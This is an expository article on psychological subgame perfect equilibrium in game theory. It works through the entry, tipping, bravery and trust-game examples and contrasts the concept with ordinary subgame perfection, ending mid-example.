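# Psychological subgame perfect equilibrium: sequential rationality when payoffs depend on the whole strategy profile

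## What are subgames, credible plans and payoffs that depend on beliefs?

Psychological subgame perfect equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. It applies to games that unfold over time and in which players care about expectations as well as results. For example, a taxi passenger may feel guilty about giving the driver less than the driver expected. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced the concept in *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (1989). Roughly, each player's plan has to be the best one available at every point of the game, while everybody's expectations stay fixed and turn out to be correct. Most of the concepts used to define it come from ordinary games, in which expectations don't affect what a result is worth to anyone.

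### The entry game

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, start from a market that one firm, the incumbent, has to itself. A competitor decides whether to enter. If it stays out, the game is over. If it enters, the incumbent either cooperates or fights a price war. The payoffs, numbers that rank the results for each firm, are these:

| What happens | Competitor's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
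|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 | 5 |
| In, then Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| In, then Fight | 0 | 0 |

This is an extensive game, a game with an explicit order of moves. To describe one, a modeller lists the players, the possible histories, the player who moves after each unfinished history, and each player's payoff at the end. A history is the sequence of actions taken up to some point. The entry game has five: the empty history before anyone has moved, In, Out, (In, Cooperate) and (In, Fight). The last three are terminal histories, because the game ends there.

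A strategy gives an action for every history at which the player would have to move, including histories that her own earlier choices rule out. In an example from *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004), player 1 can end the game at once by choosing D or continue by choosing C. If she continues and player 2 answers with E, she moves again and picks G or H. A strategy that begins with D must still name G or H, although choosing D means she never faces that choice. This matters to player 2, who cannot decide what to do after C without some view of what player 1 would do next. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading the unused part of player 1's strategy as that view. So even in ordinary game theory, a strategy is both one player's plan and the other players' belief about what she would do.

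Players may also randomise. A behaviour strategy gives, for each history at which the player moves, a probability for each available action; a definite choice is the special case of probability 1. A strategy profile collects one strategy for each player. It therefore settles the probability of every action at every history, whether or not play ever gets there, and from those numbers anyone can work out how likely each terminal history is. Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, writes player *i*'s expected payoff from a history *h* onward, under a profile σ, as

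U_i(σ | h) = Σ P(z | σ, h) · u_i(z),

where the sum runs over the terminal histories *z*, and P(z | σ, h) is the probability of ending at *z* when play starts from *h* and follows σ. If the incumbent would fight with probability *q*, for instance, the competitor expects 2(1 − q) from entering, against a sure 1 from staying out.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can raise her expected payoff by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, motivates the idea by imagining a theory that recommends a strategy to each player, with the recommendations known to everyone. If some player had reason to deviate, the theory would be self-defeating, so the recommended strategies must form a Nash equilibrium.

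The entry game has two Nash equilibria without randomisation. In the first, (In, Cooperate), the competitor gets 2 where staying out would bring 1, and the incumbent gets 2 where fighting would bring 0. In the second, (Out, Fight), the competitor gets 1 where entering would bring 0, and the incumbent gets 5 whatever it plans, because its turn never comes. The competitor also stays out in equilibrium if the incumbent plans to fight with any probability q of at least one half, because the expected payoff from entering, 2(1 − q), is then at most 1.

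(Out, Fight) relies on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. If the competitor enters anyway, the incumbent gets 0 by fighting and 2 by not fighting, so it will not fight. Game theorists call such a threat incredible. Osborne adds that this depends on the incumbent being unable to commit. If it could bind itself in advance to fight, it would keep the competitor out and get its highest payoff. In this game it can only announce a price war, which doesn't change the payoffs.

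Reinhard Selten argued in 1965 that Nash equilibria of this kind are less reasonable than others, and subgame perfection is the standard way to exclude them. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after some unfinished history. After In, the subgame is the incumbent's choice between Cooperate and Fight. The whole game is also a subgame, since it remains after the empty history. A subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE) is a strategy profile whose continuation is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The profile (Out, Fight) is not an SPE because, in the subgame after In, Fight gives the incumbent 0 and Cooperate gives it 2. The profile (In, Cooperate) gives a Nash equilibrium in both that subgame and the whole game, and is the only SPE.

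All this assumes that players see every earlier move. If a player does not know exactly what has happened, no subgame can begin at her turn, and subgame perfection may not require her choice there to be optimal. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, gave each player beliefs about how the game has gone so far and required every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. They called this requirement sequential rationality. The beliefs affect which strategy is optimal for a player, but not her payoff at any terminal history.

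It is unclear how players could form correct expectations about moves that never happen. A competitor that always stays out never learns how the incumbent would respond to entry. Osborne's main answer is to imagine that players usually follow a settled pattern but occasionally slip or experiment, so that over a long time they see every response and learn one another's full strategies. He also mentions a more deductive interpretation for finite games in which each player always has a single best action. If players in these games know one another's payoffs and know one another to be rational, they can calculate what would happen after any move.

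### Backward induction and what it relies on

That calculation is backward induction. It starts at the histories with one move left and finds the best action for whoever moves there. It then replaces that last choice with the resulting payoffs and repeats the process one step earlier, until it reaches the start of the game. In the entry game, the incumbent would cooperate after In, so the competitor enters because entering is worth 2 to it and staying out is worth 1.

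For games in which players see all earlier moves and every history is finite, Osborne and Rubinstein prove that backward induction yields exactly the SPEs. If the game also has only finitely many histories, the procedure always finishes, so at least one SPE exists. There may be more than one, because when a player is indifferent between two actions, the procedure can select either, and the choice may matter a good deal to another player. In a variant that Osborne considers, fighting and giving way are equally good for the incumbent after entry. The potential entrant then stays out in one SPE because it expects a fight, and enters in another because it expects none.

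Replacing the end of an ordinary game with a set of payoffs is legitimate only because *the payoff from a history onward depends only on play from that history onward*. In Slantchev's formula, once play has reached *h*, the only parts of the strategy profile that enter U_i(σ | h) are the probabilities of actions at *h* and later. Past actions can still affect the payoff because they are part of the terminal history, but what the profile specifies about the choices that led to *h*, or about branches that play did not take, has no effect. The incumbent facing a new rival compares 2 with 0, and neither number depends on how likely entry was or what anyone had expected the incumbent to do.

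By the one-shot deviation principle, a strategy profile in a game of finite length is an SPE exactly when no player, at any history where she moves, can gain by changing only her action there and following her strategy afterwards. If a plan with several departures were profitable, it would stay profitable without the last one, which gains nothing by itself. Removing departures in this way, from last to first, would leave a single profitable departure, which the condition rules out.

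### A tip that depends on what the driver expects

Abi takes a taxi and decides how much to tip Ben, the driver. She likes money, but she feels guilty if she gives him less than she thinks he expects. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, write her utility (her payoff, with feelings included) as

w − m − 2 · max{μ − m, 0}.

Here *w* is her wealth before tipping, *m* is the tip, a whole number between 0 and *w*, and μ is the tip she expects Ben to expect. The last term is zero if the tip is at least μ, and twice the shortfall otherwise.

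Take a wealth of 20 and suppose she thinks Ben expects 5:

| Tip | Money left | Guilt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The best tip is 5, and the pattern is general. Below μ, one more unit of tip costs her 1 in money and saves her 2 in guilt, so utility rises by 1. From μ upward there is no guilt left to save, and each further unit simply costs 1. Utility therefore peaks at m = μ. (If μ falls between two whole numbers, she picks the nearer one.)

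The number 2 matters only because it is greater than 1. In their later survey, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) replace it with a general sensitivity to guilt, and tipping the expected amount is optimal for any sensitivity above 1. Below 1, keeping the money outweighs the guilt, so the best tip is zero. The survey also measures the shortfall from what the driver actually expects, which the passenger can only guess. If she is unsure, this changes the answer slightly. With a sensitivity of 2, her best tip is the median of her guesses, while the 2009 formula gives the average. The two versions agree if she knows what he expects.

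Abi makes the only move in this game. In ordinary game theory, each tip would have a fixed payoff, and she would choose the tip with the highest one. Here, her payoff from a tip also depends on what she thinks Ben expects. A tip of 3 gives her 13 if she thinks he expects 5, and 17 if she thinks he expects 3 or less.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Ben's expectation comes from a first-order belief, a belief about what another player will do. Abi's μ comes from a second-order belief, which also covers what another player believes about behaviour. The next level covers what Ben thinks Abi thinks he expects, and the levels continue without end. The whole sequence is called a belief hierarchy. Abi's kind of guilt requires only the first two levels.

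An ordinary payoff function assigns a number to each terminal history. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti let the payoff also depend on the player's own belief hierarchy as it stood before play began. A game with such payoffs is a psychological game. Guilt is only one of the motives such games can represent. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg, Cleo suddenly pushes Dan over, and Dan wonders whether to splash a bucket of water over her in return. If he thinks she was trying to hug him, he would rather forgive her. His preference depends on what he believes she intended, even though her action is the same in either case.

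### Why this is not incomplete information

Economists already had a theory of games of incomplete information, in which beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs, play a large part. In these games, some fact that affects payoffs is not common knowledge. For example, the competitor might not know how expensive a price war would be for the incumbent, and the incumbent might not know what the competitor suspects. John Harsanyi showed how to represent this with a "type" for each player, which encodes what she knows and what she believes about the facts and about the other players' types. In the formal description, payoffs can then depend on both how the game ends and belief hierarchies, so it looks much like a psychological game.

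Harsanyi's games and psychological games differ in what the players' beliefs are about. In Harsanyi's setting, the beliefs concern facts that no player chooses, such as costs, abilities or tastes. The modeller specifies these facts and the players' initial beliefs about them before looking for an equilibrium. As Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out, the payoffs at each terminal history are therefore exogenous, meaning that they are settled before anyone solves the game. In a psychological game, the beliefs concern the players' strategies, which the solution is supposed to determine.

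In the taxi example, suppose Ben expects a tip of 5 and Abi knows it. She tips 5, his expectation is correct, and the payoffs are those in the table above. Now suppose he expects nothing and she knows that. She tips nothing, his expectation is again correct, and she keeps her 20 without feeling guilty. The rules and the money at stake are the same in both cases, but the same tips give different payoffs, so nobody could write down either set of payoffs without first knowing which solution applied.

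Some situations have both features. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's examples, Eva is out of work and her neighbour Fred, whose taxes pay for her benefits, watches how hard she looks for a job. She wants his respect, which depends on what he concludes about her talent. Talent is an exogenous fact that only Eva knows. But what Fred can infer from her effort depends on how hard he thinks talented and untalented people would try, which is a belief about strategies. So the same effort can earn Eva different respect in different equilibria, even if Fred's initial opinion of her talent stays the same.

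A psychological game becomes an ordinary game if we take a strategy profile and fix the beliefs in the payoffs at the ones that profile would make correct. Each player then has one number at each terminal history, and the tools of ordinary game theory apply. A psychological subgame perfect equilibrium is a profile that is an SPE of the ordinary game it generates in this way. Backward induction normally starts from the payoffs at the last move, but here those payoffs are not defined until we have a candidate for the whole profile.

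## How is psychological subgame perfect equilibrium defined?

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (GPS) write a player's utility as u_i(z, b_i), where *z* is the terminal history and b_i is player *i*'s initial belief hierarchy. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) credit GPS with the framework and the name "psychological game theory". Battigalli and Dufwenberg later extended the framework, including to beliefs that players update during play.

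### From a belief hierarchy to a strategy profile

A player's second-order belief is a joint distribution over the other players' strategies and first-order beliefs, and GPS build the higher levels in the same way. The distribution is joint because a player may think that strategies and beliefs are correlated, for instance that an opponent who plans to cooperate is also more likely to expect cooperation.

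GPS require the levels of a player's beliefs to agree with one another, which they call coherence. If a player's second-order belief implies a 70% chance that her opponent will cooperate, her first-order belief must also be 70%. Players must also be certain that everyone else's hierarchy is coherent, certain that everyone is certain of this, and so on. Beliefs that meet these requirements can still be wrong about what everybody will do.

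First-order beliefs in this framework cover randomised strategies as well as definite actions. *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation* (Beckmann, 2005) quotes an example from GPS. A man may be equally happy if he expects chocolates from his partner and gets them, or expects flowers and gets those. But if he expects her to choose at random, and she does, his payoff may be quite different, perhaps because he thinks she is indecisive. Being sure that she will toss a coin is also different from being sure that she has already decided but not knowing what she chose. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that the difference disappears if payoffs are linear in beliefs, which is not true in every application. In their version nobody randomises, and the probabilities in a profile describe what the other players believe.

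Equilibrium makes the infinite hierarchy in a player's payoff function much simpler. GPS require equilibrium beliefs to conform to "some commonly held view of reality". Suppose the players follow a profile σ and everybody knows it. Each player is then certain that the others follow their parts of σ, certain that they are certain of everyone else's part, and so on at every level. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) notes that exactly one hierarchy for each player fits this description. The profile σ therefore determines b_i, so a modeller can write utility as u_i(z, σ).

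This σ includes the player's own strategy, even though her hierarchy starts with beliefs about other people. Her strategy enters at the second level, in her beliefs about what the others expect her to do. When Abi tips Ben in equilibrium, he expects the tip that her strategy specifies, and she would feel guilty about giving less.

### Psychological Nash equilibrium

The profile now has two jobs: it determines what everyone expected, and it determines what happens. To ask whether a player would gain by doing something else, we have to separate them. GPS use a function with two arguments, which they call the summary form. In the notation of the previous section it is

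w_i(σ, τ) = Σ P(z | τ) · u_i(z, σ),

where σ is the profile that everyone expected, τ is the profile that the players actually follow, and the sum runs over the terminal histories. As Beckmann reproduces the definition, a strategy x_i* is a best response to σ if

w_i(σ, (x_i*, σ_−i)) ≥ w_i(σ, (x_i, σ_−i)) for every strategy x_i of player *i*.

Here σ_−i stands for the other players' strategies. A psychological Nash equilibrium is a profile σ in which each player's strategy σ_i is a best response to σ.

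The first argument is σ on both sides of the inequality. When a player deviates, she changes her act and therefore the probabilities of the terminal histories. She does not change what anyone expected, so the utility at each terminal history stays the same.

Some definitions include beliefs explicitly. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), a paper on the formal verification of psychological games, defines the equilibrium as a pair consisting of a belief profile and a strategy profile. It then uses the first equilibrium condition and coherence to simplify the utility functions.

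### The bravery game

GPS illustrate the concept with a game in which only one player moves. He chooses whether to act boldly or timidly while his friends look on. He would rather be timid, unless he thinks his friends expect him to be bold, in which case he would rather not disappoint them. Let *p* be the probability that he acts boldly, *q* the probability that his friends expect, and *r* his own estimate of *q*. The payoffs are:

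| His act | His payoff | His friends' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 − r | 2(1 + q) |
| Timid | 3(1 − r) | 1 − q |

Boldness is better for him when 2 − r is greater than 3 − 3r, which means when *r* is greater than one half. In equilibrium all the beliefs are correct, so p = q = r. We can therefore try different values of *p*, put each into the payoffs as the expectation, and see whether he would want to act as expected:

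| Expected probability of boldness | Payoff from bold | Payoff from timid | His best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Timid |
| 1/4 | 1.75 | 2.25 | Timid |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 3/4 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Bold |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Bold |

If his friends expect boldness with probability 1/4, he is certain to be timid, and if they expect it with probability 3/4, he is certain to be bold, so both expectations are wrong. Every other expectation except 0, 1/2 and 1 is also wrong, so the game has exactly three psychological Nash equilibria. In these equilibria, he and his friends get 3 and 1 respectively if he is timid, 3/2 and 7/4 if he randomises evenly, and 1 and 4 if he is bold.

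In the bold equilibrium the player gets 1, and he can't gain by switching to timidity, even though he gets 3 in the timid equilibrium. He gets 3 there because his friends expect timidity. Here they expect boldness, so being timid would give him 3(1 − 1) = 0. All the equilibria except the timid one depend on holding his friends' expectation fixed when he considers switching. If their expectation moved with his choice, his payoff from acting boldly with probability *p* would be 3 − 4p + 2p². This falls steadily from 3 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, so only the timid equilibrium would remain.

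In an ordinary game with one active player, if mixing two acts at one half were an equilibrium, every other mixture of them would be one too, because the two acts would be equally good. In the bravery game, a different mixture would come with a different expectation in equilibrium, and the two acts would no longer be equally good.

GPS allow only a player's own beliefs into his utility, so his payoff contains *r*, his estimate of the friends' expectation. Battigalli and Dufwenberg replace *r* with what the friends actually expect and find the same three equilibria. GPS also stipulate that the friends like to think of the player as bold, yet the payoff 1 − q makes them better off having expected him to be timid if he is going to be timid. Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest that 1 + q would fit the story better. This change would not affect the equilibria, since the friends have no choice to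 make.

### Adding the requirement at every history

The bravery game has one decision, so it cannot show what subgame perfection adds. GPS define a psychological subgame perfect equilibrium (PSPE) as a psychological Nash equilibrium whose strategies also form an SPE of the ordinary game that results from fixing the beliefs. As a procedure, the definition reads:

1. Take a strategy profile σ, with a probability for every action at every history.
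2. Find the belief hierarchies that σ would make correct, and put them into the utility functions.
3. Each terminal history now has one number for each player, u_i(z, σ). These numbers define the fixed-belief game.
4. Check whether σ is an SPE of the fixed-belief game. If it is, σ is a PSPE.

In symbols, σ is a PSPE if, for every unfinished history *h*, every player *i* and every alternative strategy τ_i,

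Σ P(z | σ, h) · u_i(z, σ) ≥ Σ P(z | (τ_i, σ_−i), h) · u_i(z, σ).

The probabilities of the terminal histories are calculated from *h* onward, as in an ordinary SPE, but the σ inside the utility function is still the complete profile, with its ex-ante probabilities, including those of actions that *h* has already ruled out. At the empty history, the inequality is the condition for a psychological Nash equilibrium. Because the fixed-belief game is an ordinary game, the one-shot deviation principle applies to it if its length is finite.

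Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyse a trust game that shows the difference between the two equilibrium concepts. Ann can trust Bob with some money or decline. If she trusts him, he can share the proceeds or grab them. Bob feels guilty about grabbing to the extent that Ann expected him to share. Let α be the probability, in Ann's view before play, that Bob will share if she trusts him.

| What happens | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
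|---|---|---|
| Don't trust | 1 | 1 |
| Trust, then Share | 2 | 2 |
| Trust, then Grab | 0 | 4 − 5α |

(GPS would put Bob's initial estimate of α into his utility. When beliefs are correct, it has the same value.)

In one profile, Ann declines and Bob would share with probability 1/4. If everyone expects this, α is 1/4. Ann expects 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 from trusting, less than the 1 she gets from declining. Bob never gets to move, so changing his strategy would not alter his payoff. The profile is therefore a psychological Nash equilibrium. But it fails step 4 because, with α at 1/4, Bob gets 2.75 from grabbing and 2 from sharing in the subgame after Trust, so he would grab for certain instead of sharing a quarter of the time.

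The same calculation works for any α. Every profile in which Ann declines and α is at most 1/2 is a psychological Nash equilibrium, so there is a whole range of them. Subgame perfection removes nearly all of it:

- If α is 0, grabbing is worth 4 and Bob grabs, as expected.
- If α lies between 0 and 2/5, grabbing is worth more than 2, so Bob would grab for certain and the expectation is wrong.
- If α is exactly 2/5, both actions are worth 2, and he may well share with that probability.
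- If α is above 2/5 but below 1, he prefers sharing and would do it for certain, so the expectation is wrong again.
- If α is 1, grabbing is worth −1 and Bob shares. Ann then gets 2 from trusting him, so she trusts.

That leaves three PSPEs: Ann trusts and Bob shares, Ann declines and Bob would grab, and Ann declines and Bob would share with probability 2/5. Battigalli and Dufwenberg find the same three using their psychological sequential equilibrium, which they show coincides with PSPE when utility has the form GPS assumed.

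In the last of these equilibria, play never reaches Bob's decision, but his plan to share with probability 2/5 still makes grabbing worth exactly 2 to him, the same as sharing. If he planned to share with probability 0.3 and everyone knew it, grabbing would be worth 2.5, and he would prefer to grab rather than follow the plan. Unlike the incumbent's unused threat in the entry game, Bob's unused plan helps determine the payoffs we use to judge it.

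This procedure only checks whether a given profile is an equilibrium. To find all the equilibria, we write the payoffs in terms of the unknown probabilities and solve for the values consistent with optimal play, as we did with *p* and α. GPS prove that an equilibrium exists under conditions that include continuity of the payoffs.

### Preferences that depend on the equilibrium directly

If correct beliefs reduce to σ, a modeller might leave beliefs out and let preferences depend on σ directly. Segal and Sobel (2007) do this for simultaneous-move games in *Tit for tat*. They assume that players have preferences over strategies as well as the usual preferences over outcomes, and they give conditions under which a player behaves as if maximising a weighted combination of her own and her opponents' payoffs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe the approach as letting preferences depend on the equilibrium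 distribution over actions. They also report Segal and Sobel's observation that it can be seen as a reformulation of GPS's games without a time structure.

In the two-player version that Segal and Sobel (1999) circulated earlier as a working paper, player *i* maximises

v_i(s) + a_i(σ_j) · v_j(s),

where v_i and v_j are the two players' selfish payoffs, *s* is the pair of actions, and the weight a_i depends on the opponent's strategy σ_j. The weight is positive if the opponent's strategy seems kind and negative if it seems nasty. The central assumption behind the formula is that a player is indifferent between two of her strategies if, against the same opponent's strategy, they give both players the same selfish expected payoffs.

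Their example is a dinner. One person brings beef or pheasant, and the other brings red or white wine. The cook's selfish payoff comes first:

| | Red | White |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| Pheasant | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

If only their own payoff mattered, the cook would choose pheasant with either wine. The cook likes red wine better, so red is kind and white is unkind. If the cook responds to red by putting weight a > 1/2 on the friend's payoff, beef becomes the better choice, because 15 + 30a > 20 + 20a. If the cook responds to white with a weight below −1/10, beef is again the better choice, this time as a punishment, because the friend hates it with white wine. With these weights, beef is best whenever the cook is certain which wine it will be.

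In an ordinary game, beef would then also be best against any mixture of the two wines. Here it need not be, because what the cook thinks of a bottle of red depends on how likely the friend was to bring white. If the friend chooses the wine by tossing a coin, the cook may regard this as neither kind nor unkind and give the friend's payoff no weight. Pheasant is then worth (20 + 10)/2 = 15 and beef (15 + 9)/2 = 12, so the cook brings pheasant. Assuming that the friend is selfish, Segal and Sobel find two equilibria, beef with red wine and pheasant with the coin toss. In the second, the friend gets 20 from either wine and so is willing to toss the coin.

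Segal and Sobel present this as a way to include intentions in game theory without psychological games. It does remove the hierarchy of beliefs, and the equilibrium test is the usual one of holding σ_j fixed, which fixes the weight, and checking whether the player can do better. But the 1999 formula is narrower than the GPS framework, because a player's preferences respond only to the *opponent's* strategy. In the bravery game the friends have no strategy, and the player's preferences depend on his own expected behaviour, so a weight that depends on σ_j alone could not produce the three separate equilibria. The model also has simultaneous moves, so the GPS definition is still necessary for histories that players do not reach. The GPS definition also starts from beliefs, so it assigns a utility to cases in which expectations turn out to be wrong, while preferences that depend on an equilibrium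 assume that expectations are correct.

### Can a player reason about deviating?

Beckmann argues that payoffs that depend on beliefs undermine the reasoning that makes a Nash equilibrium plausible. In the bold equilibrium of the bravery game, for example, the player needs to know his payoff from being timid to decide whether to be timid instead. That payoff depends on what his friends would believe if he were timid. If they take him to be rational, they would believe that he does whatever is rational in that case, but what is rational depends on the payoffs, which he was trying to find out. This circularity doesn't arise in an ordinary game, because its payoffs don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

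Beckmann sees that GPS avoid the circularity by holding σ fixed in the best-response condition, and he objects to this step. He thinks it secures the formal result without giving the player any reason to assume that his friends would still expect boldness if he were timid. He asks of the friends' belief, "On what basis should q′ be specified?"

The friends' beliefs are held fixed when the player's choice varies because payoffs in GPS depend on *initial* beliefs, which the friends formed before he acted. If he turns out to be timid, they will certainly revise their opinion of him, but the revised opinion is not in his utility function. The expectation that he might disappoint already exists when he chooses, so being timid can't change it, just as Abi can't lower Ben's expectation by leaving a small tip. At the moment of choice, boldness is worth 1 and timidity 0, and he doesn't need to reason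 any further about the friends. Checking an ordinary Nash equilibrium involves the same kind of supposition, since one player's choice changes while the others' strategies stay fixed.

Bjorndahl and colleagues do not discuss Beckmann, but their model gives this reply a precise form. Each player has an intended strategy, which the others hold beliefs about, and an actual strategy, which she carries out. The two must coincide in equilibrium but can differ when the player compares her options. A deviation therefore means doing something other than what she intended, while her intention and everyone's beliefs about it stay the same. This is the supposition that Beckmann finds unintelligible, and the model shows that it is at least consistent. Psychological Nash equilibria then correspond to a special class of the model's equilibria.

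It does restrict the situations the concept can describe. If the friends could see the player losing his nerve before he acted, their expectation might fall early enough to affect his payoff. The modeller would then have to include that moment in the game or make a different assumption about when the relevant beliefs form.

Beckmann also discusses an objection from the economists Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis that rationality seems to have no role left in psychological games. To calculate the payoffs, we must already know the equilibrium beliefs, and those beliefs tell us what everyone will do. The bravery game suggests that rationality still has a role. For every value of *p* between 0 and 1, there is a belief hierarchy that would be correct if the player acted boldly with that probability. Requiring correct beliefs therefore rules out no value of *p*, and the best-response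 requirement reduces the infinitely many candidates to three.

It is harder to explain how the player knows which of the three equilibria he is in. Ordinary game theory also has trouble explaining where equilibrium beliefs come from, but a player who moves alone in an ordinary game doesn't need them, because he can simply compare his payoffs and choose. In the bravery game, he has to know what his friends expect, while they have to predict an act that depends on their own prediction. Both sides can be rational whether he acts timidly or boldly.

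## How does it differ from standard subgame perfection?

A psychological subgame perfect equilibrium (PSPE) must be an ordinary subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE) of the fixed-belief game that it produces. If payoffs depend on beliefs, different profiles can produce different games. If they don't, every profile produces the same game, so the PSPEs are the SPEs of that game.

### What carries over

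Thanks to the one-shot deviation principle, we can still check a PSPE of a finite game one action at a time. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove a version of the principle for games in which the relevant beliefs may change during play.

The principle requires payoffs to stay fixed while a player considers a deviation, so it can fail under own-plan dependence, where a player's payoff changes with her own plan. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show this with a longer trust game. Ann can opt out, which brings her nothing, or trust Bob. Bob then either grabs $3 of the $4 available, leaving her $1, or lets her choose between splitting the money equally and rewarding him by keeping only $1. Ann hates to get less than she expected. If she plans to split the money equally, she is disappointed when Bob grabs the $3. If she plans to reward him, she expects $1 whatever he does, so she cannot be disappointed.

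Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to grab or to let her choose, and each dollar of disappointment lowers her utility by 10. If she plans to trust and split, she expects $1.50. When Bob grabs, she gets $1, which is 50 cents less than she expected, so her utility is 1 − 5 = −4 and the whole plan is worth (−4 + 2)/2 = −1. Trusting and rewarding is worth 1. Suppose instead that she plans to opt out, but to split the money if she ever got the chance. Changing only her opening move lowers her utility from 0 to −1, and changing only the division lowers it from 2 to 1 at the point where she would divide. Making both changes raises her utility at the start from 0 to 1. Even then she would want to go back to splitting if Bob let her choose, so no plan is best both at the start and later on. This cannot happen in a fixed-belief game, because the expectation that Ann measures her disappointment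 against stays the same while she compares plans.

### Why backward induction has no place to start

Suppose Bob cares only about money in the original trust game. He would grab, because grabbing pays him 4 and sharing pays him 2. Ann would then get 0 from trusting him and gets 1 from declining, so she declines. This is the only SPE, as *Actions, beliefs and feelings* (Attanasi and Nagel, 2008) points out for a version about two business partners.

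The method would still work if guilt always lowered Bob's payoff from grabbing by a fixed amount *g*. He would compare 4 − *g* with 2, and there would again be a single SPE unless *g* were exactly 2. Any finite ordinary game also has a single SPE if players move one at a time, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between two terminal histories.

In the psychological version, grabbing gives Bob a payoff of 4 − 5α, where α is the ex-ante probability that he would share. Bob moves last and knows everything that has happened, but we still cannot work out what he would do without knowing α, which itself describes what he would do. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg make a similar point about a game with reciprocity. The last mover chooses between two ways to end the game, so in ordinary theory her best choice would not depend on her beliefs, but here it does.

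What we can do is guess a profile, work out the payoffs and then go backward. The trust game has four profiles without randomisation:

| Expected profile | Bob's payoff from grabbing | Bob's best action | Ann's best reply to it | Same as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, Share | −1 | Share | Trust | Yes |
| Trust, Grab | 4 | Grab | Don't | No |
| Don't, Share | −1 | Share | Trust | No |
| Don't, Grab | 4 | Grab | Don't | Yes |

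Backward induction works normally in every row, but it only tests the guess.

The table shows two of the game's three PSPEs. In the third, Ann declines and α is 2/5, which leaves Bob indifferent. The fixed-belief game with these payoffs, treated as an ordinary game, has infinitely many SPEs because Bob could share with any probability *r*. Ann would trust him if *r* were above one half and decline if it were below. But only *r* = 2/5 reproduces the payoffs we started with.

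In an ordinary game, a tie like Bob's is a coincidence, and almost any small change in the payoffs removes it. In the psychological game, the equilibrium expectation creates the tie, so a small change in the payoffs only shifts the expectation at which Bob is indifferent. If his payoff from grabbing were 4 − 5.1α, he would be indifferent at an α of about 0.392 instead of 0.4, and there would still be three PSPEs. Ruling out accidental ties therefore does not restore uniqueness.

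### Guilt and reciprocity in the same game

The number of equilibria depends on how strong Bob's guilt is. Attanasi and Nagel write his payoff from grabbing as 4 − 2γα, where 2α is the money that Ann expects after trusting him and γ is his sensitivity to letting her down. (They use Bob's estimate of α after Ann has trusted him, but in equilibrium it equals α.) The game above has γ = 2.5. Their results for all values are:

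| Sensitivity γ | Don't, Grab | Trust, Share | Equilibrium in which Bob randomises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Yes | No | None |
| Exactly 1 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Between 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | α = 1/γ, and Ann trusts |
| Exactly 2 | Yes | Yes | α = 1/2, and Ann may do either |
| Above 2 | Yes | Yes | α = 1/γ, and Ann declines |

When γ is below 1, grabbing gives Bob a payoff above 2 even if Ann was certain that he would share. We then know his choice without knowing α, so backward induction can start as usual. It fails only when expectations can reverse the last mover's choice.

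Oddly, in the last column, Bob shares less often when he is more prone to guilt. He shares with probability 0.8 at γ = 1.25 and 0.4 at γ = 2.5. When his guilt is stronger, he stays indifferent only if Ann expects less of him. Arguments from stability, or from what Ann's decision to trust reveals about her expectations, can eliminate some of the equilibria in the table that subgame perfection alone cannot.

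Guilt produces several equilibria because it makes expectations self-fulfilling: the more Ann expects Bob to share, the more he wants to. Reciprocity, the wish to return kindness for kindness, can have the opposite effect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg keep the moves and money of the trust game but replace Bob's guilt with reciprocity, following a theory by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger. Ann is being generous if she trusts Bob while expecting him to grab, but is mostly helping herself if she trusts him because she is sure he will share. Her kindness in trusting him is 3/2 − α. Bob's kindness to her is 1 if he shares and −1 if he grabs, and his payoff is his money plus 4/3 times the product of her kindness and his.

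If Ann was certain he would share, sharing is worth 2 + 2/3 to him and grabbing is worth 4 − 2/3, so he grabs. If she was certain he would grab, sharing is worth 4 and grabbing 2, so he shares. Either way, he does the opposite of what she expected. The only equilibrium has α = 3/4, where both actions are worth 3. Ann trusts him because she expects 1.5 from doing so.

In an ordinary game with the same tree, backward induction would always find an SPE without randomisation, but this game has none. This again depends on the strength of the motive. If the factor were below 2/3 instead of 4/3, Bob would grab regardless of what Ann expected, and if it were above 2, he would share regardless.

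### Two states that cannot be solved one at a time

The expectation in Bob's payoff concerns his own decision. Payoffs in one part of a game can also depend on behaviour in a separate part. In a made-up example, a coin toss that everybody sees decides who must answer an embarrassing question, Nina on heads or Sam on tails. Whoever answers gets 0 for telling the truth and 1 − 2*t* for lying, where *t* is the ex-ante probability that the *other* person would tell the truth if selected. Perhaps a lie is easy to excuse if the other person would have lied too.

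After heads, only one decision remains, and Nina makes it. In an ordinary game we could compare her two payoffs and ignore tails altogether. Here her payoff from lying is 1 if Sam would lie and −1 if he would be honest, so we need to know what Sam would have done in a state that has not occurred. His payoff depends on her in the same way. Write t_N and t_S for the probabilities that Nina and Sam tell the truth:

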